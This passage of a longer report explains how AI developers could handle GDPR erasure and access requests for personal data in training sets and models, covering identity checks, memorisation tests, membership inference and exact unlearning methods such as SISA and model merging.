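A credential is also only as trustworthy as its issuer. Lauradoux describes how an authoritarian state could issue a genuine passport with a dissident's name and an agent's photograph, or how an official could sell one. The state could use the passport to spy on the dissident through an access request, or to remove the dissident's blog from a European service through an erasure request. Lauradoux didn't try this for ethical reasons, and no real case is known. Zero-knowledge proofs wouldn't prevent it, because the state's signature would be valid. Hansen and Büttner recommend that a neutral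 body issue the digital identities, but it would still rely on government records. Evidence that the state doesn't control, such as a login to the blog, is a better defence.

People also lose access to their accounts, and those asking about old posts are especially likely to have lost theirs. A service could collect a phone number from every user in case they later need to prove a request is genuine, but the GDPR advises against keeping personal data solely for potential requests. Lauradoux sees a conflict between security and data minimisation here. The conflict is greater for access requests than for erasure requests, where weaker evidence is often enough.

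### The best method for Ana

Ana should first send the three web addresses, which also make the post easier to find, and offer to prove that she controls the forum account. If the developer wants proof, posting a code on her forum profile would be better for her than using a passport or a wallet.

If she has forgotten her password, she can probably reset it through the email address she used at the time. If that address no longer exists, the forum's operator might confirm that she wrote the post, although she would have to give the operator some evidence. If the forum has closed, she may have no proof. Even then, the developer should generally erase the post, but it should not grant an access request on the same evidence.

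Ana will probably want to delete the original post as well, so that the developer doesn't scrape it again. She should keep the forum account open until the developer finishes its check, or she will have nowhere to put the code.

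## Finding a person's data in the training set and the model

To erase Ana's post, the developer has to look for it in both the training set and the model. The developer can search the training set directly but can only test the model, by prompting it and reading the answers or by calculating the probability it assigns to a particular text. The CNIL suggests searching the training set first, if the developer still has it, and then checking whether the model has stored what the search found.

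### Searching the training set

Suppose that one of the two sites that copied Ana's post kept the text but removed her name and username.

Most people would start by searching for Ana's name. That search would find the original post and the copy that kept her name, but miss the unnamed copy. The two pages it found would also be hard to pick out, because if her name appears on 40,000 pages in the training set, nearly all of them will be about the politician. Adding the illness as a search term would remove most of the politician's pages, but Ana would have to tell the developer about the illness, and the search would still miss the unnamed copy.

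A search for a sentence from Ana's post finds all three copies and almost nothing about the politician. Ten ordinary words in a row are usually enough to single out one text, and Ana can choose a sentence that doesn't mention the illness. An exact search misses translations and rewordings, and it can miss a copy that only uses a different style of apostrophe. Many developers already use near-duplicate detection software to remove repeated pages before training. The same software could find slightly altered copies of Ana's post.

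The CNIL suggests a third method for a developer whose scraped text is too large to search easily by keyword. The developer could ask people for the addresses of the web pages concerned and keep an index of the addresses it scraped. This index would be modeled on that of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Common Crawl's index gives the file that holds each page and the page's position in that file. The CNIL adds that the GDPR does not require a developer to keep every address.

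| Search | What Ana supplies | What it finds | What it misses | Other people's data it brings up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Her name | The original and one copy | The unnamed copy | Thousands of pages about the politician |
| Exact text | One distinctive sentence | All three copies | Translations and rewordings | Very little |
| Web address | The addresses she knows | The pages at those addresses | Copies she doesn't know about | Replies on the same forum page |

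The developer can combine the last two methods. Ana sends the address of the original post, and software finds that page in the training set. It then takes a few distinctive sentences from her post and searches for them in the rest of the set. This finds copies that Ana doesn't know about. She doesn't have to send the text, and no employee has to read about her illness.

Ana can run some searches herself before she writes to anyone. Common Crawl's index is public, so she can check whether the archive includes the forum page. Infini-gram, a free tool from researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, finds exact phrases in several openly published training sets. It uses a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there, so it can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. This takes about 40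 steps for a trillion positions.

Neither tool covers the private training sets of the large commercial developers. If Ana finds her post in Common Crawl, she learns only that a developer could have obtained it there. Whoever runs the tool also receives her search, which is another reason to pick a sentence that doesn't mention the illness.

### Prompts about one person

The developer can start testing the model with any prompts the requester supplies. The CNIL suggests that someone who has a copy of the training text could give the model part of it and ask for the rest. Ana can do this easily because she knows which opening makes the chatbot continue her post, but most people don't know what to type.

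A prompt can also give a misleading result if it includes the fact it is testing for. If Ana asks the model whether she has a particular illness, it may just say yes. A useful prompt stops before that fact, so the model has to supply it.

The CNIL therefore also recommends that developers have their own procedure, such as a list of carefully chosen prompts to run with the information the person has provided. A developer that no longer has the training set can work from the kinds of data it contained. For Ana, the list could include openings of different lengths, with and without her name, all run with web search off so that the answers come from the model. The developer should run the same prompts with an invented name. If the model gives the invented person the same illness, the link probably comes from the rest of the prompt and not from Ana's name.

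Every answer the model generates may contain personal data about someone else, especially if it confuses Ana with the politician. A developer has the weights, so it can avoid much of this by running the whole post through the model once and calculating from the token probabilities how likely a word-for-word continuation is. Estimating a small probability from generated answers takes much more work. To be 95% confident that the post appears in fewer than one answer in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 answers without a match.

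The calculation covers only the post's exact wording, though. A model that never quotes the post might still generate a paraphrase that reveals Ana is ill.

### Scoring a fact against alternatives

Unlearning methods generally assume that the developer already knows what to remove. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) presents a test meant to help developers find this out. It tests for facts without relying on a single wording.

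Its dataset, WikiMem, comes from Wikidata, a public database of facts that volunteers maintain. It covers 243 properties of people, such as occupation, spouse and blood type, each recorded for at least 100 people. For these properties it has more than 5,000 sentence templates, with blanks for the person and the fact, and 100 alternative values per property, taken from other people. The test of one fact works as follows:

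1. Fill a template with the person's name and the true value, then with each of the alternatives.
2. Calculate the probability that the model gives each version.
3. Do the same with invented names that look similar, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe".
4. Score each value by how much more probable it is with the real name than with the similar ones, and rank the values.

If the true value comes first, the model has passed for that template. Staufer's formula also includes a comparison with a generic "this person", but with the weights used in the paper that term cancels out. What remains, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, is

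score = log(probability with the real name) − average log(probability with similar names).

With invented numbers, the test for Ana's illness might look like this:

| Value | Probability with Ana's name | Typical probability with similar names | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's illness, which is rare | 2% | 0.01% | 5.3 |
| Asthma | 5% | 4% | 0.2 |
| Diabetes | 8% | 9% | −0.1 |

In this example, the model would name diabetes more often than Ana's real illness, so a few ordinary prompts could easily miss the link. The score still reveals the link because her name makes her real illness 200 times as probable.

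Staufer tested 15 open models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Pythia and Qwen families, with 410 million to 70 billion parameters, on facts about 200 people listed in Wikidata. Half of the people had a large web presence and half had a small one. The facts were their occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. On a strict measure of how consistently a model ranks the true value first across different wordings, Llama 3.1 8B had memorised 38.8% of the facts about the well-known people and 22.4% of those about the others. Its rate for the well-known people rose above 80% when one successful wording was enough.

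Staufer suggests that the lenient measure may be closer to the law, where it matters whether someone could obtain the data by reasonably likely means. This makes sense, since a stranger needs only one prompt that works. But the lenient measure is also more likely to be met by chance. With 100 alternatives and 11 wordings, guessing would put the true value first at least once in about 10% of cases, if the wordings were independent. A developer using this measure should therefore also run it on invented people, to see how often it gives a false alarm.

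The result for lesser-known people is also hard to apply to Ana. Those people were still in Wikidata, unlike most private people, and a model can often guess someone's language or citizenship from their name. Comparing "Jane Doe" with "Enaj Doe" may not correct for such guesses, because the scrambled name no longer suggests the same background.

The test can't separate namesakes either. If the politician once campaigned about Ana's illness, the score could be high even if the model had never seen her post. Adding details that distinguish Ana from the politician may not help. When Staufer added up to four facts about each person, the memorisation rates fell in every model, possibly because the extra facts made more of the alternatives plausible. So a developer has little reason to ask Ana for her home town or occupation just to run this test.

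The developer does need to know Ana's illness, because the test requires a true value. If the developer has already found her post, software can take the illness from there. Otherwise, Ana has to disclose her illness, which the developer may not already know, to find out whether the model contains it.

### Results for ordinary people

*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) adapts the method to commercial models, whose providers don't let outsiders score a sentence of their choice. Its tool prompts the model to finish the last word of a sentence such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho". The tool tries the first two letters of the true answer and 20 random pairs of letters, with up to five wordings for each property.

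Eight models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, were tested on 100 famous people and 100 invented names. The answers mostly converged on one value for the famous people and were more scattered for the invented names. But consistent answers were often wrong. For example, many models kept giving "+1" as a phone number. For medical conditions, often fewer than 20% of the selected answers were right, even though the models converged on them fairly strongly.

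In two further studies, a total of 303 adults in the EU used the tool to test GPT-4o on their own names. The model was right at least 60% of the time for 11 of the 50 available properties. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports that its accuracy was 94% for sex or gender, 83% for sexual orientation and 74% for eye colour.

These figures don't show that GPT-4o had memorised anything about the participants. A model that answered "heterosexual" for everyone would also score well on sexual orientation. The researchers point out that accuracy stayed high for less common traits such as blue eyes, but the prompts may have helped the model guess. The prompts included the first two letters of the true answer, while the random letter pairs always contained a vowel, so "bl" could come only from the true answer. The comparison with a generic person should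 correct for some of this, though perhaps not all.

Names also gave the model clues. Its answers were accurate 50.3% of the time for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, compared with 28.4% for the rest. Staufer and colleagues conclude that a correct answer alone can't show whether the model memorised a record, inferred the fact from context, combined several indirect clues or guessed what is common. Some facts are much better evidence than others because they are harder to guess. A random guess at a full date of birth has less than a 1 in 35,000 chance of being right, while a guess at someone's sex is right about half the time.

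Someone who doesn't know which text the model learned from can't test whether the model continues it word for word. They may have to rely on a fact test and should treat the result as a hint.

People may also be reluctant to use such tests on the data they worry about most. In a survey of 155 EU residents, participants worried most about phone numbers, medical conditions and home addresses, but when they could choose what to test, under 3% chose their phone number or a medical condition. A developer that asks everyone to type in the sensitive fact will probably put off many people who most need the test.

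### The limits of membership inference

Membership inference estimates whether a given example was in a model's training data. The CNIL mentions it as a way to find out whether a model has learned something about a person. It relies on the fact that a model usually gives text a higher probability after training on it. But a model also gives a high probability to any text that is easy to predict, so a high probability alone is weak evidence that the text was in the training data.

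In the strongest methods, the tester therefore trains extra models, called reference models, some with the example in their training data and some without it, and checks which group the real model resembles more. This is rarely practical for a large language model, because training even one reference model costs so much.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test at an unusually large scale in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters and used 128 reference models in most of their tests. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the test gives a higher score to a random training passage than to a random passage from outside the training set. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

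For models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model's AUC was only 0.553. Methods without reference models take less compute but often do no better than chance. Some researchers have reported AUCs of around 0.8 for these methods, but they compared older training text with newer text, so their tests may have detected only the difference in age.

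A test with an AUC of 0.553 would give the developer very little evidence about whether the model trained on Ana's post. As a rough illustration, suppose the scores for training passages and other passages follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the other passages would flag only about 14% of the training passages. If the developer initially put the chance that the model had trained on her post at 50%, a positive result would raise it to 58%. With the best AUC, it would rise to about 75%.

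The three copies of Ana's post might make it easier to detect. In one experiment, training a small model on each example twice instead of once raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. These figures may not apply to commercial models, which are far larger than any that Hayes and colleagues tested, because vulnerability didn't rise or fall steadily with size.

Membership inference also isn't very useful here, because a developer that has the training set can search it for the post directly. The developer still needs to know whether someone can extract the post from the model, and Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could detect an example and how easily they could extract it. A negative membership inference result could therefore falsely reassure the developer and Ana.

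The test works better on fine-tuned models, which a developer has trained further on a smaller dataset, such as its users' chats, because the original model is available for comparison. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports strong results from comparing the two models only at the words that the fine-tuned one fails to predict. Where it predicts correctly, both models usually give the word a high probability, so the comparison reveals little. This method could help someone whose chats a company used for fine-tuning, but for a post in the original training data, there is no earlier model to compare against.

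*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to audit a finished model without retraining it. The method uses random-looking strings that already occur in web text, such as file hashes, because an auditor can easily generate new ones of the same kind for comparison. It helps measure how much a model leaks in general, but not whether the model was trained on Ana's post, because the post is ordinary prose.

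### When a developer says it cannot identify someone

A developer can train on a passage without knowing whom it is about. GDPR Article 11, *Processing which does not require identification*, covers such cases. If a controller's purposes don't require it to identify people, it doesn't have to keep, acquire or process extra information to identify them just to comply with the GDPR. If it can show that it is unable to identify someone, it must tell them so where possible, and the rights of access and erasure don't apply unless the person provides additional information that makes identification possible.

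Two recitals help to interpret this rule. gdpr-info.eu's *Recital 64 Identity Verification* states that a controller should not keep personal data solely to respond to potential requests. But activeMind.legal's *Recital 57* states that a controller should not refuse additional information that a person offers to support their request. So when Ana sends the address of her post, the developer has to look for the post.

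Article 11 removes a duty but does not itself ban anything. Grasshoff and colleagues go further than the text when they describe it as prohibiting controllers from processing additional information solely to identify someone. Under that reading, a developer could cite Article 11 to claim it isn't allowed to test its model for Ana's post. Other rules still limit what the developer can collect for the test.

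Controllers have already misread Article 11 of the GDPR in ways that suit them. IAPP's *Article 11 GDPR processing data that does not require identification* discusses a Croatian contact-tracing app from 2020 whose privacy policy effectively ruled out collecting additional data to handle requests, even if users offered it. A controller may find that the information someone provides is not enough to identify them, but it can't decide that before seeing the information.

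AI developers can make a stronger version of this excuse. The CNIL accepts that, in general, a controller can't currently find everything a model has memorised about a particular person unless that person provides more information. A developer could cite this to claim that it can't identify anyone in its model, and reject every request. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that the argument could become a "dangerous loophole" if interpreted too broadly.

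In 2018 Veale, Binns and Ausloos argued in *When data protection by design and data subject rights clash* that some privacy measures make it hard for a controller to grant people their rights, while a capable outsider can still identify them. Removing names from a training set could have this effect. A search of the set for Ana's name would find nothing, but anyone with a copy could paste a sentence from her post into a search engine and find the forum.

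The main reply to the loophole charge is that making everyone findable would be worse. To answer every request completely, a developer would have to work out whom each passage is about, including passages without names, and link those about the same person. It would then have a file on everyone in the training set, most of whom never made a request. A curious employee, a hacker or a government could look up anyone in it. Tests on the model carry a similar but smaller risk, since they may reveal other people's data. Grasshoff and colleagues argue that helping one person exercise their rights shouldn't compromise other people's privacy.

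This is a good argument against building an index of people, but not against looking up a web address Ana supplied. An index of addresses doesn't group pages by person, although some addresses contain usernames. A full-text index is riskier because anyone with access can search it for a name. The developer could reduce that risk by accepting only searches of ten words or more and recording who runs them.

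Regulators could also check whether a developer that claims it can't search its training set for a person's data already searches it for its own purposes. Developers often search their training sets for questions from the benchmarks they use to test models, to make sure that the models weren't trained on the answers. A developer that can do this can also search for Ana's post and find it.

If a developer has deleted its training set, it can only test the model. If the tests find nothing but can't rule out memorisation, the CNIL recommends telling the person that the model may still have memorised their data. Ana could respond by sending another prompt.

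## Exact unlearning

Deleting Ana's post from the training set does not change the trained model. Exact unlearning produces a model with the same probability distribution as one trained without the forget set, here the three copies of her post. The other training examples form the retain set.

The definition refers to distributions because training depends partly on chance. The weights start at random values and the software feeds in the examples in a random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Let *A* be the training procedure, *D* the training set, *F* the forget set and *U* the removal procedure. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, count removal as exact if

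*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*) has the same distribution as *A*(*D* without *F*).

Any particular model must be just as likely to result from training on Ana's post and then removing it as from never training on it. It isn't enough for two models to give the same answers to a list of test prompts. Nobody can confirm exact unlearning by inspecting one finished model either, because the guarantee comes from the procedure. (Whether an outsider can check that the developer followed the procedure is a separate problem.)

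The guarantee covers only the forget set. If the developer's search missed the copy without Ana's name, the model can still learn the post from that copy. A model can also occasionally produce text it wasn't trained on, because some text is predictable. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents that were not in its training data, and it completed 0.1% of them almost word for word.

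### Full retraining

The simplest exact method is to delete the forget set and train a new model from scratch on the rest. Shrishak's *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, an expert report on erasure in AI that the EDPB commissioned, describes retraining as effective and practical for small models but very expensive for large ones.

Training even a fairly small language model takes a lot of computing. Shi and colleagues trained one with 7 billion parameters on 512 high-end chips for three days, or nearly 37,000 chip-hours. The leading commercial models take far more. After retraining the base model, a developer also has to repeat every later step, such as fine-tuning and safety tests. No developer is likely to retrain a model for each erasure request.

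### Sharding and slicing

The best-known way to make exact unlearning cheaper is SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed it for neural networks in general, before today's chatbots existed. With 20 shards, it works as follows:

1. The developer splits the training set at random into 20 equal parts, called shards. Each example goes into only one shard.
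2. It trains a separate model on each shard. The 20 models share nothing during training.
3. Within each shard, it divides the data into slices. It trains the model on the first slice and saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at that point. It then adds the second slice, trains further, saves another checkpoint, and so on.
4. To answer a question, it runs all 20 models and combines their predictions, by majority vote or by averaging their probabilities.
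5. To remove an example, it deletes the example from its shard, returns to the last checkpoint from before that slice was added, and retrains that one model from there.

This is exact because the other 19 models were never trained on the example, and the checkpoint was saved before training reached it. The developer also has to delete the later checkpoints, which were trained on the example.

Most of the reduction in retraining comes from sharding. Slicing helps less because the deleted example may be in an early slice, in which case the developer has to redo nearly all of that shard's training. On average, slicing reduces the work by at most a third, however many slices there are.

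Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each. On a set of shopping records, it handled 8 deletions 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and on pictures of house numbers it handled 18 deletions 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder set of pictures in 1,000 categories, it handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining. The share of ImageNet pictures with the right label among the model's top five guesses fell by more than 19 points, because each model had too few examples of each category to learn from.

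Accuracy fell much less when the researchers started with a model trained on public data and used SISA only for further training. With ten shards, top-five accuracy dropped by less than one point. But SISA then can't remove data used to train the original model, which is usually where a scraped forum post would have been used.

SISA would probably work badly for a large chatbot. Each of the 20 models would learn from only 5% of the text, and the developer would have to run all 20 to produce each word of an answer.

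### The cost of several deletions

With 20 equal shards, removing one example means retraining on 5% of the data, ignoring the slices. If *K* deletions fall at random, each shard has a 0.95<sup>*K*</sup> chance of escaping all of them, so the expected number of shards to retrain is

20 × (1 − 0.95<sup>*K*</sup>).

The developer can also handle deletions one at a time, which costs about 5% of a full training run each.

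| Deletions | Expected shards affected | Work if handled together | Work if handled one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 14% | 15% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% | 100% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% | 300% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% | 500% |

Full retraining takes 100% of the computation however many deletions the developer handles together, so SISA's advantage has almost disappeared at 60 deletions. Bourtoule and colleagues similarly found that the advantage ends when the number of deletions reaches about three times the number of shards.

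They thought this would rarely matter, because Google's experience with search results suggested that people ask for the removal of only about one item in a million. At that rate, a training set of a billion web pages would still face 1,000 deletions. If the developer handled them together, it would need more than 300 shards to save much retraining, and each shard's model would learn from less than 0.3% of the text.

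*K* counts pieces of data, not people. Ana's one request covers three copies of her post, which are probably in three different shards. A request from someone who has posted on forums for years could affect all 20 shards.

Putting all of a person's records in the same shard would limit the retraining for each request to one shard, but the developer would need an index of everyone in the training set, which would create its own privacy risks. Grouping would also save almost no retraining when 100 different people ask for erasure, because their records would still be spread over nearly every shard.

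Grouping copies of the same text would be less intrusive. The software that developers use to find near-duplicates could put all three copies of Ana's post in one shard without identifying her.

Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest grouping the data of people who are likely to ask for erasure, so that most deletions affect a few small shards. In a simulation with three countries whose residents made requests at different rates, this reduced retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. Predicting which individuals will ask would require profiling each of them. A developer could get some of the benefit without profiling by sorting text by source, with forums in some shards and technical manuals in others. The researchers warn that people whom a model treats unfairly may be especially likely to ask for erasure, and that grouping their data could make the model's predictions about them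 worse.

### Removable parts in language models

More recent methods for language models keep some of the training data's influence in a part that the developer can take out.

FlexOlmo is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains several smaller networks called experts and a router that chooses which of them process each token. Shi and colleagues trained a model on public web text, then trained a separate expert on each of several other datasets, such as news, code and Reddit posts, while keeping the public model's weights fixed. Each expert has its own entry in the router, so the developer can remove a dataset by deleting its expert and router entry, without retraining.

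A version of FlexOlmo with four datasets scored an average of 47.8 on a range of tests, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on the same data all at once scored 51.5, using about twice the computing power. Removing the news expert from a larger version of FlexOlmo made it worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks changed little.

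The score of 47.8 includes an optional step that weakens the claim that unlearning is exact. The researchers adjusted the whole router using public documents chosen because they resembled the private datasets. If the developer later removes one expert, the remaining router entries may still reflect that choice of documents. Without this step, the score was 46.7.

Each expert corresponds to a dataset, not a person, so deleting an expert to erase Ana's post would also discard everything else the model learned from that forum data. The developer could instead retrain the expert without her post. This would take far less work than starting again, because each expert trained on 50 billion tokens and the public model on a trillion. But a scraped post would most likely be in the public web text, where the experts don't help. To use this design for erasure, a developer would need to train separate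 experts on forums and similar sources from the beginning.

Model merging can remove data used in fine-tuning. In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a separate copy of a model on each client's data, record how much each weight changed, and add all the changes to the original model. Suppose three clients' data change one weight by 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, a total of 0.4. To remove the second client's data, the developer fine-tunes on it again, gets the same −0.1, and subtracts it, which leaves 0.5. This works only if the repeated training gives exactly the same result, so the developer has to keep the same random settings, software and hardware.

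Simply adding the clients' changes together can leave the merged model no better than the original, as it did in one test with 200 clients. SIFT-Masks addresses this by assigning each weight a random direction before training and letting every client's data move it only in that direction. It also stores a mask for each client, which lists the weights their data changed, and applies changes only to those weights when serving that client. This restored nearly all the lost performance in the 200-client test, and some of it in others. The masks for 500 clients take up about as much space as 16 copies of the model.

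Kuo and colleagues report that merging needs up to 250 times less computing than ordinary retraining. That figure assumes that all 500 clients eventually ask for removal and that the developer would otherwise retrain after every request. If the developer retrained after every 50 requests, merging would need only 4.5 times less computing.

SIFT-Masks could help a company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' chats, since it already knows whose chats they are. It doesn't suit scraped text, because the developer would first have to work out whose text it is. The company also has to recognise each user to apply the right mask. The experiments used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

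In-context learning leaves the model's weights unchanged. The developer puts a few worked examples in the prompt, before the user's question, and the model follows their pattern. To remove an example, the developer must choose a replacement as if the removed one had never been available. *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning* (Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called ERASE. It sorts the examples into groups and picks a typical one from each, using rounding so that removing one example rarely changes the groups.

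Deletion then takes almost no computation, but every answer takes more because the prompt is longer. On one test task, with two examples per prompt, ERASE used less computation overall than fine-tuning only if users asked fewer than about 5,200 questions per deletion. On another task the limit was about 40. Handling deletions together favours retraining here too, because the limit of 5,200 would fall to 52 if the developer handled 100 at once. ERASE was about as accurate as fine-tuning on some of the 15 tasks and clearly less accurate on others, and the researchers couldn't predict which.

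*LMEraser* (2024) applies a related idea to image classifiers. It trains small add-ons on private data while the main model stays fixed, and retrains only the affected add-ons after a deletion. Removing half of one dataset lowered accuracy from about 73% to 70%.

Developers must choose one of these methods before training, and none of them removes anything from the large base model. If a chatbot has already learned Ana's post through ordinary training, full retraining is still the only exact way to remove it.

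### Scheduled retraining and exclusion from future runs

A developer can collect erasure requests and handle them in one retraining run. The CNIL accepts periodic retraining and expects the developer to supply users with the updated model, if necessary under a contract that requires them to use only a regularly updated version.

Suppose a developer trains a new model every six months and fixes the training set a month before release. An erasure request that arrives just before this cut-off takes one month to reach the model, and one that arrives just after takes seven. The average is four months, but the GDPR allows three at most. To keep every request within three months, the developer would have to start a new training run every two months or use a filter in the meantime.

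Shrishak describes combining scheduled retraining with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one example can affect the model. The developer deletes the data from the training set when a request arrives, and replaces the model with a retrained one after enough requests have built up. Differential privacy alone is not exact unlearning, because examples must still have a small effect on the model for it to learn anything.

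Some companies may have no plans to retrain models for erasure. *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, by Microsoft product manager Kota, describes privacy teams that delete the source data, exclude the person from all future training, and leave existing models as they are. Kota argues that a developer can guarantee and audit exclusion today, while unlearning is not yet reliable enough. The argument applies only if the training was lawful, the request comes from one person, and tests show that the model isn't memorising or leaking data. Kota acknowledges that no regulator has tested this position in an enforcement case. Ana's request fails the last condition because the chatbot reproduces her post, and it may fail the first.

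Exclusion and exact unlearning lead to the same result if the developer retires the old model and trains the new one from scratch. If the developer keeps training the old weights instead, the new model inherits whatever the old one learned from Ana's post. Grasshoff and colleagues make this point about models that learn continually, where each version depends on all the earlier ones. Text that the old model wrote can also carry the post into a new model's training set. Exclusion works only if the developer can recognise the post in later scrapes.

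### Whether the law requires retraining

The CNIL treats retraining as a question of proportionality, weighing the risk to the person against the developer's freedom to conduct a business. Under that freedom, it considers the computing power, staff and money retraining requires, as well as its environmental impact. The CNIL adds that if unlearning techniques improve, developers will have to grant some requests they can now refuse on these grounds.

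Other scholars read Article 17 more strictly. Juliussen and colleagues, quoted by Grasshoff and colleagues, argue that a request for full retraining has a legal basis in Article 17 because retraining is the only unlearning method with a theoretically proven guarantee.

The text of the GDPR gives this reading some support. None of the five exceptions to erasure mentions cost. The regulation does mention cost or effort in the duty to tell other organisations about an erasure, so its drafters could have included a similar limit on erasure itself. The CNIL has a different basis for considering cost. It regards the right to erasure as essentially following from the right to object, under which a controller may continue if it has compelling legitimate grounds. This is reasonable when a person's request relies on an objection. It is less convincing when the request relies on the processing being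 unlawful, because that ground involves no such balance. If the developer had no justification for using Ana's health data, it is hard to see why the expense of retraining should let it continue.

But Juliussen and colleagues' conclusion doesn't quite follow from their premise. SISA gives the same guarantee as full retraining, at least for models trained with it. More importantly, Article 17 requires the erasure of personal data and does not mention the distribution of models. Under the EDPB's test, a model no longer contains Ana's data once the likelihood of extracting it is insignificant. A method that reliably achieved this with less computation than retraining might satisfy the law without being exact. If no such method exists, the case for retraining is much stronger.

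The outcome of the CNIL's test also depends heavily on when the developer retrains. If a training run costs €10 million, spending that on one request would look disproportionate in most cases, but handling 1,000 requests in the same run brings the cost down to €10,000 each. If the developer is about to train a new model anyway, leaving out Ana's post costs almost nothing. So a developer may be able to justify not retraining immediately, but could hardly justify including the post in the next run.

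A regulator could also ask whether the developer made retraining more expensive than necessary. A company has a weaker claim that removal costs too much if it fine-tuned one model on all its customers' chats when separate, removable parts would have worked nearly as well.

### The data a developer must keep

Exact unlearning needs training data, and most of it belongs to people who haven't asked for anything. What the developer has to keep depends on the method:

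| Method | Data needed to carry out a deletion | Is Ana's own post needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | The whole retain set | Only to find the copies |
| SISA | The rest of the affected shard, and earlier checkpoints | Only to find the copies |
| Deleting an expert | None | No |
| Retraining an expert | The rest of that expert's dataset | Only to find the copies |
| Merging | The client's data, to repeat the training | Yes, until the subtraction |
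| In-context examples | The other examples | Only to find the copies |

With SISA, the developer can't know in advance which shard a request will affect, so in practice it must keep all the shards. Merging needs less of other people's data, but the developer must train on the requester's data once more before deleting it.

Keeping training data for exact unlearning conflicts with data minimisation. If a developer would otherwise delete its training set, keeping billions of pages so that it can later erase a few of them does more harm to privacy than good. The CNIL doesn't require developers who can't identify the people in their training data to keep that data for possible retraining. Most large developers probably keep their training data anyway to build the next model, so they can hardly refuse to use it for erasure as well.

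### Comparing the model before and after

Exact unlearning protects Ana from someone who has only the new model, but someone who also has the old one can compare the two to infer what the developer removed. Chen and colleagues showed in 2021 that this comparison can reveal whose data was deleted, as Shrishak explains. In 2024 Bertran and colleagues showed that an attacker can even reconstruct the deleted data if the model is simple enough.

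In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) extended this to language models. Their attacker knows the first part of a removed text and can see the probabilities that the models from before and after the removal give to each possible next token. The attack favours tokens that became less probable after the removal. In one setting, it scores each token by squaring its old probability and dividing the result by its new probability.

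Suppose the text is Ana's post, and the next word is the name of her illness. The old model gives it a probability of 10%, and the new one gives it 1%. Both models give "flu" 30%, so the old model alone would suggest "flu". The attack gives "flu" a score of 0.3 and Ana's illness a score of 1, so it picks the right word.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two fairly small models on several datasets, then repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of the data. On BBC news articles, they measured how often an attacker could recover the rest of a removed passage exactly:

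| Model | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |

On invented medical records, having both the old and new models raised the rate from 14% to 21%. The low rates for the new model alone show that the retraining worked. Most of the danger comes from the old model, and comparing the two models adds to it.

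These models had been trained on the same small dataset two or three times, so they had probably memorised more of it than a large model memorises of a typical web page. The attacker also needs the old weights or a record of the old model's probabilities, which is realistic if the developer publishes its weights. A chatbot that returns only text reveals much less, but anyone who saved an old answer containing Ana's post could notice that the new version no longer produces it.

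For Ana, the main risk may be that someone learns she asked for erasure. Her post is still on the forum, so there is little need to reconstruct it. But if her post is the only difference between two versions of the model, the change suggests that she complained, and perhaps that the post is true.

If the developer handles 1,000 people's deletion requests together, an attacker who finds a difference doesn't know whose data caused it. This helps against someone searching for any deleted person, but much less against someone who already suspects Ana's data was deleted and has the first line of her post. Wu and colleagues found that the amount of data removed had little effect on how much of each text they could recover.

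Other changes to the model also do little to hide the removed text. When the researchers added ten times as much unrelated text as they had removed, the attack became only slightly less successful. Adding enough noise during training to cancel the attack's advantage left the model barely better than it was before fine-tuning. A developer can protect Ana better by withdrawing the old version when it releases the new one, and by not showing users the model's probabilities.

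## Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves roughly as if it had not seen the forget set. It needs far less computation than retraining, so a developer might use it on a chatbot that has already learned Ana's post. Some methods have a proven bound on how much the forget set can still affect the model, but so far these methods work only on small or simple models. Researchers have no such bound for the methods they use on large language models, and the evidence for those methods comes from tests.

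### The guarantee of certified removal

As before, let *A* be the training procedure, *D* the training set, *F* the forget set and *U* the removal procedure. *U* achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set *S* of possible models,

*P*(*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*) is in *S*) ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × *P*(*A*(*D* without *F*) is in *S*) + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. In words, no outcome is more than *e*<sup>ε</sup> times as likely after removing Ana's post as after never training on it, or the other way round, apart from a small allowance δ. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact.

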